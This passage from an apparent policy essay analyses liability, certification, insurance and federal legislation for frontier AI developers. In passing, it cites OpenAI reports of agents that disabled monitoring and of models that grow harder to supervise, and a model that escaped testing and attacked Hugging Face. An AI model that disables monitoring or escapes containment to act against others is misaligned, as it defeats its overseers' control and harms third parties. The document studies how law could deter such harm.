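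A developer remains responsible after the sale for updates under its control. If another company builds a defective model into its own product, both that company and the developer can be liable. But a developer can usually defend itself by proving that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence could help companies whose engineers don't fully understand their own models.

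None of this would have helped Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. The model that did most of the damage was also never on the market, and the directive doesn't make companies liable for products they haven't released. It therefore gives developers more reason to protect the people who use their products, but hardly any to contain their experiments.

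In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have filled part of the gap. It covered fault-based claims by businesses as well as individuals. In some cases, courts could have presumed that a company's breach of a duty of care led to the AI's harmful behaviour. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European business in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on its own country's ordinary liability law, so developers face different rules across the EU, much as they do across American states.

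### When candor becomes evidence

Bonta built part of his case from OpenAI's own publications. He cites its October report about agents that disabled monitoring and a research report from a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. He also uses OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, to show that the company knew the danger. Outsiders learned something useful from all three. A cautious lawyer might now advise OpenAI's rivals not to publish anything similar.

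Bonta is also suing over what OpenAI didn't publish, so the company can't conclude that silence would have been safe. Whether disclosing an incident saves a developer money depends on how likely outsiders are to discover it anyway. Suppose a developer learns that its agents have broken into another company, and outsiders have a one-in-five chance of finding out without its help. If reporting the break-in would lead to lawsuits costing $30 million, staying silent has an expected cost of $6 million, before counting any extra penalty for the cover-up. Reporting costs less only if that extra penalty would be more than $120 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, and the law may not require the developer to report the break-in.

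Van der Merwe and colleagues warned in 2024 that the same fear might lead developers to avoid investigating risks, and they suggested three ways to prevent this. Legislators could require companies to investigate and document their risks, instruct courts to treat good records as evidence of care, or switch to strict liability for certain risks. Under strict liability, a memo showing that engineers knew about a problem would hurt the company less because the victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The memo could still help the victim prove causation.

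Another remedy is to keep the report out of court. American law already does this for the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. People suing an airline for damages can't use the board's conclusions about the cause, but they can obtain the underlying facts and hire their own experts. A similar rule for AI could let a developer tell officials frankly what went wrong, while victims could still get system logs and question employees under oath. In the example above, if this protection halved the cost of reporting to $15 million, an extra penalty of $45 million for a cover-up would be enough.

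Protecting a company's reports puts victims at a disadvantage, because without the report they might never have thought to ask for the logs. It could also reward a company for admitting something that was about to become public anyway. Legislators could reduce both problems by protecting only prompt and complete reports, and by requiring the company to tell the people it harmed.

Supporters of Bonta's approach could object that companies don't need such favors because concealment is already risky. Uber, for example, hid a 2016 data breach that affected 57 million people. It paid the American states $148 million in a 2018 settlement, and its former security chief was convicted of obstructing a federal investigation. An AI company would also have to worry about whistleblowers, investors and embedded evaluators. But Uber's case is well known because the cover-up failed, and if most cover-ups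 succeed, companies may reasonably take the risk.

The two approaches complement each other because a developer weighs the consequences of reporting against those of getting caught. Legislators could make the consequences milder for developers that report and harsher for those that get caught, without excusing the original harm. Research papers are harder to protect than incident reports. No law required OpenAI to publish its finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, and a court could not punish a company for concealment because it decided not to write such a paper.

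## California's SB 813 and liability protection for certified developers

A legislature can also encourage developers to meet a stricter safety standard than the law requires by offering them a safe harbor from some lawsuits. In 2025, California's SB 813 proposed near-total immunity for accidents in exchange for meeting such a standard. The version that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 gives developers no immunity.

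### From regulatory markets to an opt-in shield

The exchange grew out of a proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their scheme, the government chooses an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every company must buy services from one of these regulators, which compete to find the best methods. A regulator that fails to achieve the outcome can lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark hope that private regulators will attract more expertise and adapt faster than an agency, while elected officials still choose the goals.

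Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the competing private regulators but lets developers decide whether to join. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813. His system would work as follows:

1. The government licenses several private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry.
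2. A developer can opt in to one body's safety and security standards. The body audits the developer about once a year.
3. While the developer holds a certificate, people can't sue it for injuries or losses that a user causes by misusing its models.
4. If the developer stops meeting the standards, the private body can withdraw the certificate, and the protection ends.
5. If a private body ignores violations, the government can revoke its licence. Every developer that relied on that body then loses its protection.

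Ball would certify companies instead of individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly and use some they never release. He wants several private bodies because he thinks a single powerful regulator would attract lobbying, including from professions that fear competition from AI.

The fifth step gives developers a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But officials might hesitate to revoke a certifier's licence, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a single revocation could expose half the industry to lawsuits at once, including companies that had followed every rule.

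### What stays outside the shield

The shield would cover cases such as a criminal using an AI system to steal someone's bank login. Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which don't have to compensate victims of telephone fraud. The comparison is imperfect because telephone companies don't listen to their customers' calls, whereas frontier developers already screen requests for help with biological weapons and could screen for other crimes.

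A certified developer would still be liable in several situations:

- It acted recklessly or deceitfully, or was grossly negligent.
- The harm came from its own use of a model and not from a customer's.
- The claim is under another kind of law, such as civil rights or consumer protection.

More than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, Ball wrote that OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding people. His proposed liability protection would therefore probably not have blocked California's lawsuit against OpenAI. He also suggested that the protection could weaken or end for incidents above a threshold such as $500 million in property damage.

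### How SB 813 lost its shield

The first version of SB 813, from March 2025, would have required the attorney general to license private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. If a model was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, the defendant could have used the certification as a complete defence. The only exception was for claims of intentional misconduct, so the defence would have covered even gross negligence.

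The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The bill's only penalty would be for the certifier, which could lose its licence.

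At the hearing on 29 April 2025, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to a weaker protection. A certificate would create a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and a victim could overcome it with evidence to the contrary. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the later versions, which show how the protection shrank:

| Version | Who approves the private bodies | Effect in court |
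|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | A certificate defeats the claim unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | A certificate creates a presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | None specified |
| July 2026 | A new state commission | An audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case |
| September 2026 (enacted) | Government Operations Agency | The same as in July |

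By 5 January 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes the new version but gives no reason for the change. Trial lawyers and consumer and children's groups had criticized the presumption, and by July they were no longer among the opponents listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Several AI safety groups now supported the bill, and removing the presumption probably helped McNerney win them over.

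He had little industry support to lose. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade association, had opposed the bill even when it offered near-total immunity. They complained about undefined terms such as "heightened care" and wanted companies to have more influence over the certifiers. After the immunity was removed, TechNet objected that the bill "lacks clear incentives".

The June version of the bill would have had the commission publish an advanced safety standard, well above the legal minimum, for specialist auditors to apply. It also lost both the commission and the standard before it passed. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records the last votes, on 30 August, as 67–6 in the Assembly and 39–0 in the Senate.

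### What the law offers now

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The law lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations (IVOs). The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify.

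Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods. The agency considers whether the applicant has the necessary expertise and independence, and it must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. An IVO can charge a developer a market rate for an assessment, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. Nobody has to hire an IVO, and the law no longer mentions certificates for models.

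A developer that hires an IVO gets one modest benefit in court. If someone sues over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025 that courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, so the provision adds little. It may even hurt a developer that never fixed a problem its auditor found.

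If the audit reduced the hypothetical developer's chance of losing in court after a disaster from 50% to 45%, its expected damages without the $200 million precaution would fall from $100 million to $90 million. The $10 million saving could pay for an audit but not for the precaution. The law also does not penalise a developer for ignoring the IVOs, because missing a standard does not by itself create liability.

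IVOs may matter more if another law makes developers use them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft federal bill that would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### The case for a shield

With a liability shield, developers would know in advance what they have to do to avoid negligence claims, and a certificate would confirm before they released a model that they had done it. Without the shield, a developer in a negligence case learns what counts as reasonable care only after the harm, when a judge or jury decides.

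The Consumer Attorneys reply that a company can already defend itself by showing that it met a meaningful standard. That is true, but doing so may take a long trial. The presumption in the May 2025 version would not have solved this, since a victim could still have gone to court with contrary evidence. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warns that the presumption might have led to more lawsuits, and more complex ones. Giving companies much more certainty would require a stronger shield, which would block some valid claims.

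The other main argument for a shield is that it rewards developers for exceeding the legal minimum. Under SB 53, a developer can protect itself by promising less in its safety framework, but a developer that wanted a certificate would have to accept a standard someone else wrote. Private bodies could also update their standards faster than a legislature could, and Ball adds that they could help rival companies share safety information without breaking antitrust law.

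The California Senate Judiciary Committee suggests that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough to motivate developers to get certified. This may work for risks to the customers themselves. But customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, so a certificate without legal benefits would probably do less to prevent malware or biological attacks.

Ohio has offered a similar exchange since 2018, giving businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches. Companies already used those frameworks widely, whereas the Chamber of Commerce and other business groups describe AI auditing as "virtually non-existent" and without comprehensive standards. A legislature that offered AI developers the same defence today would protect them for meeting standards that nobody has tested for long.

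### Victims, lenient certifiers and shallow audits

The most direct objection to a liability shield is that it leaves some victims with nobody to sue. A coalition of consumer and children's groups argued that the first version of SB 813 would let a developer recklessly cut corners and still escape liability if its system accidentally shot down a passenger plane. Ball's narrower shield avoids that result. It also lets victims sue the person who misused the model, but that person may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. A legislature could require certifiers to deposit money for such victims, which would also put the certifiers' own money at risk.

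Developers could also shop for a lenient certifier, as they could for an auditor, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee warns of a race to the bottom. Under the first version of the bill, certifiers would have audited their own independence, and the attorney general could not have changed their plans. Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself and thought that only a handful of organisations could qualify. With so few certifiers, the state would gain little from competition and might be reluctant to revoke a licence.

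Judging certifiers by results can expose low standards when accidents are frequent enough to count, as car accidents are, but not when the harm is a rare catastrophe. This weakens a possible reply from supporters of regulatory markets, that certifiers would avoid being too lenient because the government would judge them by results and could take away their licences. Suppose one certifier's only client has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and another's has a 2% chance. There is an 86% chance that neither client causes one in five years, which would leave the two certifiers with the same disaster record. Officials would then have to compare smaller incidents and near misses, many of which California's reporting rules leave out.

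A certificate could also protect a developer after a superficial audit. SecureBio had four business days to examine GPT-6 Astra. If an audit that short had given OpenAI liability protection, the company would have had less reason to allow a longer one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee adds that certified developers would have little financial reason to look for new risks, and calls this a "check-the-box" approach to safety. Ball replies that the private body would keep auditing the company and could withdraw the certificate at any time. But an annual audit may miss a danger that appears a week later, when only the developer is in a position to notice it.

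### What certification would have to demand

In the running example, the precaution saves the company $100 million in expected damages under strict liability, or $50 million if courts hold it responsible only half the time. A complete liability shield reduces either saving to zero. A partial shield that cut the chance of being held responsible from 50% to 25% would reduce the saving from $50 million to $25 million.

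The company already refuses to pay $200 million for the precaution, so the shield doesn't change that decision. But the shield might also lead the company to stop paying for cheaper precautions. If the same protection cost $40 million, the company would buy it under liability but would have no financial reason to buy it with a complete shield. Certification therefore has to require at least every precaution the company would have taken under the threat of lawsuits.

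A well-designed shield could achieve more than liability alone. A certified company escapes all of its expected damages, which are $200 million without the precaution, and not just the $100 million that the precaution would save. It would therefore accept a certificate that required it to spend up to $200 million. If the precaution cost $150 million and courts always held the company responsible, the results would be:

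| | Liability alone | Shield, precaution required | Shield, nothing required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company take the precaution? | No | Yes | No |
| Company's expected cost | $200 million | $150 million | $0 |
| Expected harm | $1,000 million | $500 million | $1,000 million |
| Expected harm left with victims | $800 million | $500 million | $1,000 million |

An empty certificate helps the company at the victims' expense. A demanding one can leave both better off, but it can also hurt victims if it only requires precautions the company would have taken anyway. If the precaution cost $80 million, liability alone would make the company take it, and victims would bear $400 million of the expected harm. With the shield, they would bear $500 million because they would no longer receive damages.

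The reward is also limited by how often courts hold developers responsible. If they did so only half the time, avoiding liability would be worth $100 million, and the company would turn down a certificate that cost it $150 million. Under a negligence standard, a developer that takes reasonable care should already win in court, so a certificate mainly protects it from legal costs and mistaken rulings.

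Under Ball's suggested limit on the size of protected incidents, a $50 billion disaster would not be covered, so the company would keep whatever incentive it now has to prevent one. It might still accept expensive precautions against disasters in return for protection from smaller claims. Victims of the smaller incidents would bear more of their own losses, which is easier to justify if the legislature gives them another source of compensation.

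California could now test the independent verification organisations (IVOs) before deciding whether to give their certificates more weight in court. IVOs have to send the state annual reports, but the first isn't due until at least 12 months after designation, which probably means 2029 if the agency uses all the time it has. The reports must summarise each IVO's methods and any relevant changes in its funding. They don't have to include audit findings, so legislators would need further evidence to tell a demanding IVO from a lenient one.

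## Insurance for frontier AI developers

An insurer pays when its clients cause harm, so it has a financial reason to find out how careful they are. If it sold a developer $20 billion of cover and mistook a 2% annual chance of disaster for 1%, it would undercharge by $200 million a year. A certifier that approves a careless developer can lose its licence, but it doesn't pay for the harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, therefore prefers compulsory liability insurance to California's independent verification organisations (IVOs). He argues in AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that nobody in the IVO system has money at stake in the way an insurer does.

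### How an insurer can act as a regulator

The most detailed analysis of this idea for AI comes from Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, though the company didn't fund the research. He describes several tools that insurers use to reduce claims:

- Prices: they charge careful clients less.
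- Inspections: the insurer of American nuclear plants employs nuclear engineers and bases premiums partly on what they find.
- Conditions: they refuse to cover a client that doesn't follow certain safety practices.
- Deductibles: they make the client pay the first part of any loss.
- Research and lobbying: American car insurers pay for crash tests, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

These tools can work. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in the hope of a discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer.

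But insurance also gives clients a reason to be less careful, because someone else will pay for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a $40 million precaution would cut a developer's chance of causing $5 billion of harm from 2% to 1%. If the developer has to pay for that harm itself, the precaution saves it $50 million on average, so it takes the precaution. If it is fully insured and its premium is the same either way, the precaution saves it nothing, so it skips it. With a $4.5 billion deductible, the precaution would save the developer $45 million on average, which restores most of the incentive, but the insurer would then cover only $500 million of the harm.

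A liability insurer can also cut its costs by helping clients avoid blame, without making anyone safer. Trout cites research which found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging information hidden. He thinks strict liability would make this less worthwhile, because evidence of carelessness would matter less.

### When insurance reduces harm

Trout's model compares these effects in four steps:

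1. The efficient level of care is the point at which another dollar spent on safety would prevent just a dollar of harm.
2. Distortions such as competition or overconfidence move companies away from that level, usually below it.
3. Insurance lowers care further through moral hazard.
4. The insurer's efforts to prevent losses raise it again.

Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's conditions add more safety spending than moral hazard removes. Suppose the efficient level of safety spending is $500 million, but a developer would spend only $200 million without insurance. If moral hazard removes $50 million and the insurer's conditions add $150 million, the developer spends $300 million, which is still too little but more than it would have spent uninsured. If the conditions add only $20 million, the developer spends $170 million, and the public would have been safer without the insurance.

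An insurer can't improve the safety of a company that already takes the efficient level of care. Trout therefore expects insurance to do little about mistakes that customers notice, since customers already reward companies for avoiding them. He sees much more potential for insurance to help with rare accidents that do more than $100 million of damage to outsiders. One of his examples, written seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes.

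The pollution studies he cites fit this pattern. Insurance for frequent, small leaks had weak effects and sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance for catastrophic leaks, such as those from waste storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm.

### Trout's verdict on frontier AI

Trout finds several distortions that insurers might correct:

| Distortion | How it affects frontier developers | What an insurer could do |
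|---|---|---|
| Race for customers | Preventing a rare disaster brings little advantage over rivals | Require the same minimum from every client |
| Research that rivals can copy | Each developer would rather let another pay for it | Pay for research that helps all its clients |
| Shared reputation | One company's disaster could turn the public against all of them | Enforce standards across the industry |
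| Overconfidence | Founders of young companies tend to underestimate rare dangers | Employ specialists to study those dangers |

Trout argues that developers neglect rare disasters, citing rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted more priority for safety research. He doesn't estimate how much insurance would reduce this neglect, and his model relies mostly on theory and on other industries. He also thinks developers wouldn't buy enough cover voluntarily, because overconfident companies are the least likely to want it.

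One researcher found, contrary to his earlier work, that judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay for all the harm it causes, wasn't the main problem. He tested whether developers could pay an unexpected $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks any company can insure. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it. Smaller start-ups probably couldn't, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have to persuade investors to rescue them.

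His figures date from 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that the company was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Raising $20 billion would probably be easier for OpenAI now, although investors might abandon it after a disaster. OpenAI might still be unable to pay for a $200 billion disaster.

It is less clear whether the industry is too big to fail. A company that expects a government rescue has less to fear from a disaster. Trout thinks AI is becoming important enough to the economy and national security that governments would want to save the industry. But the companies responsible for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill seem to have received little such help, and an AI disaster might lead to strict regulation instead of a rescue. Insurance would help only modestly, because it would reduce the company's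 need for public money only up to the policy's limit, and the company could still hope for a rescue if damages were larger.

### Premiums and the $200 million precaution

In the running example, a developer that can lose at most $10 billion in court declines a $200 million precaution that would cut the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The precaution would pay for itself if the company could lose $20 billion, or $40 billion if courts held it responsible only half the time.

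The company has no reason to buy more cover against this disaster voluntarily. A $20 billion policy would cost at least $400 million a year, and the company would still lose its own $10 billion because the harm is so large. The extra money would go to the victims. A law could make the company buy the policy anyway, but that would change its behaviour only if the premium depended on the precaution:

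| | No insurance | $20 billion of cover, fixed premium | $20 billion of cover, premium based on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium without the precaution | None | $400 million | $400 million |
| Premium with it | None | $400 million | $200 million |
| Saving on the premium | None | None | $200 million |
| Saving on the company's own expected loss | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Does it take the precaution? | No | No | Yes |

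With a fixed premium, the law improves compensation for victims but does not make the company more careful, and it may make the company less careful about smaller accidents that the policy covers in full. If the premium is based on risk, taking the precaution saves the company $300 million.

If courts held the company responsible only half the time, both savings would halve, to a total of $150 million, and the company would not take the precaution. It would need $30 billion of insurance on top of its own $10 billion, which is more than Trout thinks the insurance market can supply.

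A lower premium also can't compensate for a long delay. If the delay caused by the precaution let rivals take $1 billion of the company's sales, a $300 million saving would be far too small. Trout recognises that accurate premiums alone wouldn't change the competition for customers. An insurer could do more by making the precaution a condition of cover for every developer. Rivals would then have to accept the same delay, and the company would keep most of those sales.

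### AI insurance in 2025 and 2026

Insurers already cover some AI mistakes, often unintentionally. According to Trout, brokers in 2025 generally expected ordinary business policies to pay for copyright violations and false answers from chatbots, because the policies didn't exclude them. But some insurers were adding exclusions, and Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, was preparing exclusions for generative AI.

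While some insurers withdrew from AI, the start-ups AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and AiShelter offered AI insurance, as did the established insurers Chubb and Munich Re. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, January 2026) describes start-ups and a few specialist insurers filling the gaps that larger insurers had left. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, September 2026) emphasises the withdrawal. Allen wants the government to help build an insurance market that speeds up the adoption of AI.

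Allen's concern is separate from how to make developers safer. If a travel agency's policy excludes chatbot errors, the agency bears the losses and may demand a more reliable chatbot or stop using one. Covering those errors would encourage the agency to use AI, but would reduce the harm they cause only if the insurer also checked the chatbot.

None of the new products Trout lists covers a catastrophe. Ordinary policies also almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for each incident. If one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits under a policy with a $5 million limit, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total. The current market therefore gives frontier developers little reason to prevent the disasters that most concern governments.

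Insurers could still influence developers by demanding independent audits before selling cover. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, expects this to happen and told Fortune that "insurance moves fast". According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AIUC has helped fund his new institute. Insurers would lose money if they relied on audits that were too lenient, so they may demand stricter audits than developers would commission for themselves.

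### A mutual insurer for AI developers

Trout wants a law that requires developers to insure against catastrophes and encourages them to create a specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by its policyholders. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because no outsider would then have money at risk.

Rajiv Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist argued for such a mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, published on 22 September 2026 (Dattani 2026). Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, and all three have a professional interest in AI insurance. They argue that courts are too slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements instead of expert investigations. With the developers' own money at stake, the mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool their safety research.

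Members of a mutual insurer have good reason to inspect each other before a loss occurs. Suppose six developers each contribute $2 billion, and one then causes a $9 billion loss. Each member loses $1.5 billion, so the five that did nothing wrong lose $7.5 billion between them. But the careless member also loses only $1.5 billion, instead of the full $9 billion it would have had to pay without the mutual. The mutual therefore has to charge riskier members more and be willing to expel them, or it will make members less careful.

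The mutual could also pay for research that no developer would fund alone. A $60 million project that reduced each of the six members' expected losses by $20 million would save them $120 million in total.

Members couldn't do this well without giving rivals access to their incidents and safety methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. That body could write the same rules a mutual would, but its members wouldn't automatically share the cost when one of them broke the rules.

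*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, models AI insurance on the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. The insurer encouraged people to build with brick and helped improve firefighting equipment. But nuclear power is a closer comparison, because the victims of an AI accident may have no connection to the developer, whereas a homeowner whose house burns down is among the victims.

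### What nuclear power suggests

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators share the cost of a serious accident in layers. In 2024 the amounts were as follows:

1. Each operator bought $500 million of private insurance for each site, from a group called American Nuclear Insurers.
2. If an accident cost more, every operator in the country would have had to contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors.
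3. Together these layers provided about $16 billion, and the operators' liability stopped there.

The cap makes insurance affordable, but it doesn't limit the actual harm, as *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out. The Fukushima accident in Japan cost roughly ten times the $16 billion cap. A $20 billion cap for AI would leave victims of the $50 billion disaster with $30 billion of losses unless the government paid. It would also protect the developer's own $10 billion, removing the $100 million saving in the last two columns of the table. The premium would then be the company's only financial incentive to prevent the disaster.

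The operators' main safety body is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practices. A company must belong to INPO to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), and INPO's inspections help set the company's premium. Trout regards this as an unusually successful case of an industry regulating itself, and the United States has had no nuclear accident as serious as Three Mile Island since.

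It is hard to tell how much of this record is due to the mutual, because INPO, NEIL and stricter federal regulation all followed the same accident. American Nuclear Insurers was already covering operators at the time, so having an insurer wasn't enough to prevent the accident. Trout suggests that mutuals work better than insurers owned by outside investors, but NEIL covers its members' own damaged plants and lost power, while American Nuclear Insurers covers harm to the public. An AI mutual would have to cover harm to third parties, for which Trout says moral hazard is usually worse.

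INPO also relied on the government. It once forced out two executives at a plant owner by leaking damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can revoke a plant's licence. No American agency has that power over frontier developers. Another weakness is that INPO membership is voluntary. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join. An AI mutual would have the same difficulty recruiting new developers unless the law required them to be insured.

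The timing of members' payments also matters. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make frontier developers jointly responsible for damages that a bankrupt rival can't pay. Its supporters hope this liability would lead developers to monitor each other and form a mutual, as many large American law firms have. But a 1975 amendment to the Price-Anderson Act required nuclear operators to help pay for one another's accidents after they happened, and Trout notes that the operators didn't build an effective safety body until after Three Mile Island. He thinks premiums paid in advance are more likely to change behaviour than a bill that may never come.

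### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

Nobody has data on past AI catastrophes, so insurers can't work out their probability the way they do for car crashes. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, replies that the US government already has insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. Trout also thinks insurers can price known dangers that they can't measure well, such as nuclear accidents. They do much worse with dangers that nobody has imagined. Terrorism cover became scarce and expensive after the September 2001 attacks because insurers hadn't expected losses on that scale.

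An insurer can reward the right precaution without knowing the exact risk. If it thought the precaution in the running example cut the chance of disaster from 4% to 3%, it would charge far too much but still offer the correct $200 million discount. The insurer does need to estimate how much the precaution reduces the risk, which is harder. If it believed the reduction was only a quarter of a percentage point, it would offer a $50 million discount, and the company wouldn't take the precaution. Better safety tests would therefore help insurers even without a history of disasters.

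### Few members and one shared disaster

Insurance works best when many clients face separate risks. A car insurer can pay for crashes because most of its customers don't crash in a given year. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and they use similar methods. A flaw in a shared safety technique could cause accidents at several companies at once, leaving a mutual insurer with fewer unaffected members to cover the losses.

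A mutual would also have to hold a lot of capital. European rules require insurers to hold enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. A $20 billion loss with a 1% annual chance is twice as likely as such a year, so under a similar rule a mutual with only this risk would need almost the full $20 billion. If its members could earn an extra 5% a year by investing the money elsewhere, holding it would cost them $1 billion a year, five times the expected loss of $200 million. A large general insurer could use the same capital to cover hurricanes too, because an AI disaster and a major hurricane are unlikely to happen in the same year.

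Instead of paying in advance, members could promise to pay after an accident, as nuclear operators do. This would be much cheaper, but it would lose some of the discipline of advance payment. The promises would be worth least after a disaster that ruined the whole industry.

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes that developers buy private insurance, that an industry pool cover smaller, recurring losses, and that the federal government back insurance against extreme losses. Government backing would solve much of the capital problem, but officials would have to charge careless developers more. A fixed charge would create the same moral hazard as a private insurer's fixed premium. Trout notes that the government's terrorism insurance programme doesn't base its charges on risk, and there is evidence that it has made insurers less careful.

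A small membership also makes peer review harder. Six developers that expect to review each other every year might agree to be lenient. Having their own money at risk would give them less reason to do so, but together they would lose at most the limit of the cover plus whatever the responsible company could pay itself. They could still care too little about the harm beyond that amount in a $50 billion disaster.

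### Antitrust law

A mutual would let competitors agree on rules that affect when they release their products. A compulsory two-month test might prevent a disaster, but it would also protect each member from faster rivals. Before the mutual proposal appeared, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. That accusation would apply even more strongly to an insurer that every developer had to join. The mutual's members could keep a new company out of the market by refusing to insure it.

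Trout thinks a government mandate could protect the mutual's members from antitrust claims over their safety practices. Legislators could limit that protection to standards a public agency has approved, and let developers appeal if the mutual rejects them. They could also let developers buy equivalent cover from another insurer. That would weaken the mutual's power over newcomers, but it would also let a careless developer look for a more lenient insurer.

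## The FRONTIER Act, state laws and industry influence

Congress could replace much of this state-by-state effort with a single law. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would give federal officials powers that California and Illinois lack, such as setting minimum standards for safety frameworks and stopping a dangerous model. As introduced, it would also prevent states from making their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

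### What the bill would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers based on their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold | Publish a transparency report with each new model and report safety incidents |
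| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire a compliance auditor every year and register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. This could fix the main weakness of California's SB 53, which lets a developer protect itself by promising less. If the Under Secretary required two months of outside testing, no large developer could promise only one month. But the bill leaves the content of these requirements almost entirely to the Under Secretary, who could set weak ones.

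The bill's definition of a safety incident is broader than California's. The theft of model weights or the loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have 72 hours to report it. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face if one of the models involved exceeded the computing threshold. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, responded to the attack by seeking more rules on containing models.

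The IVO's work would go beyond the Illinois audit, which mainly checks whether a company kept its promises:

1. The developer gives the IVO unredacted records and access to its staff and systems.
2. The IVO reports at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any weaknesses, and the IVO then has seven days to judge the plan.
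4. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
5. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check the IVO's findings.

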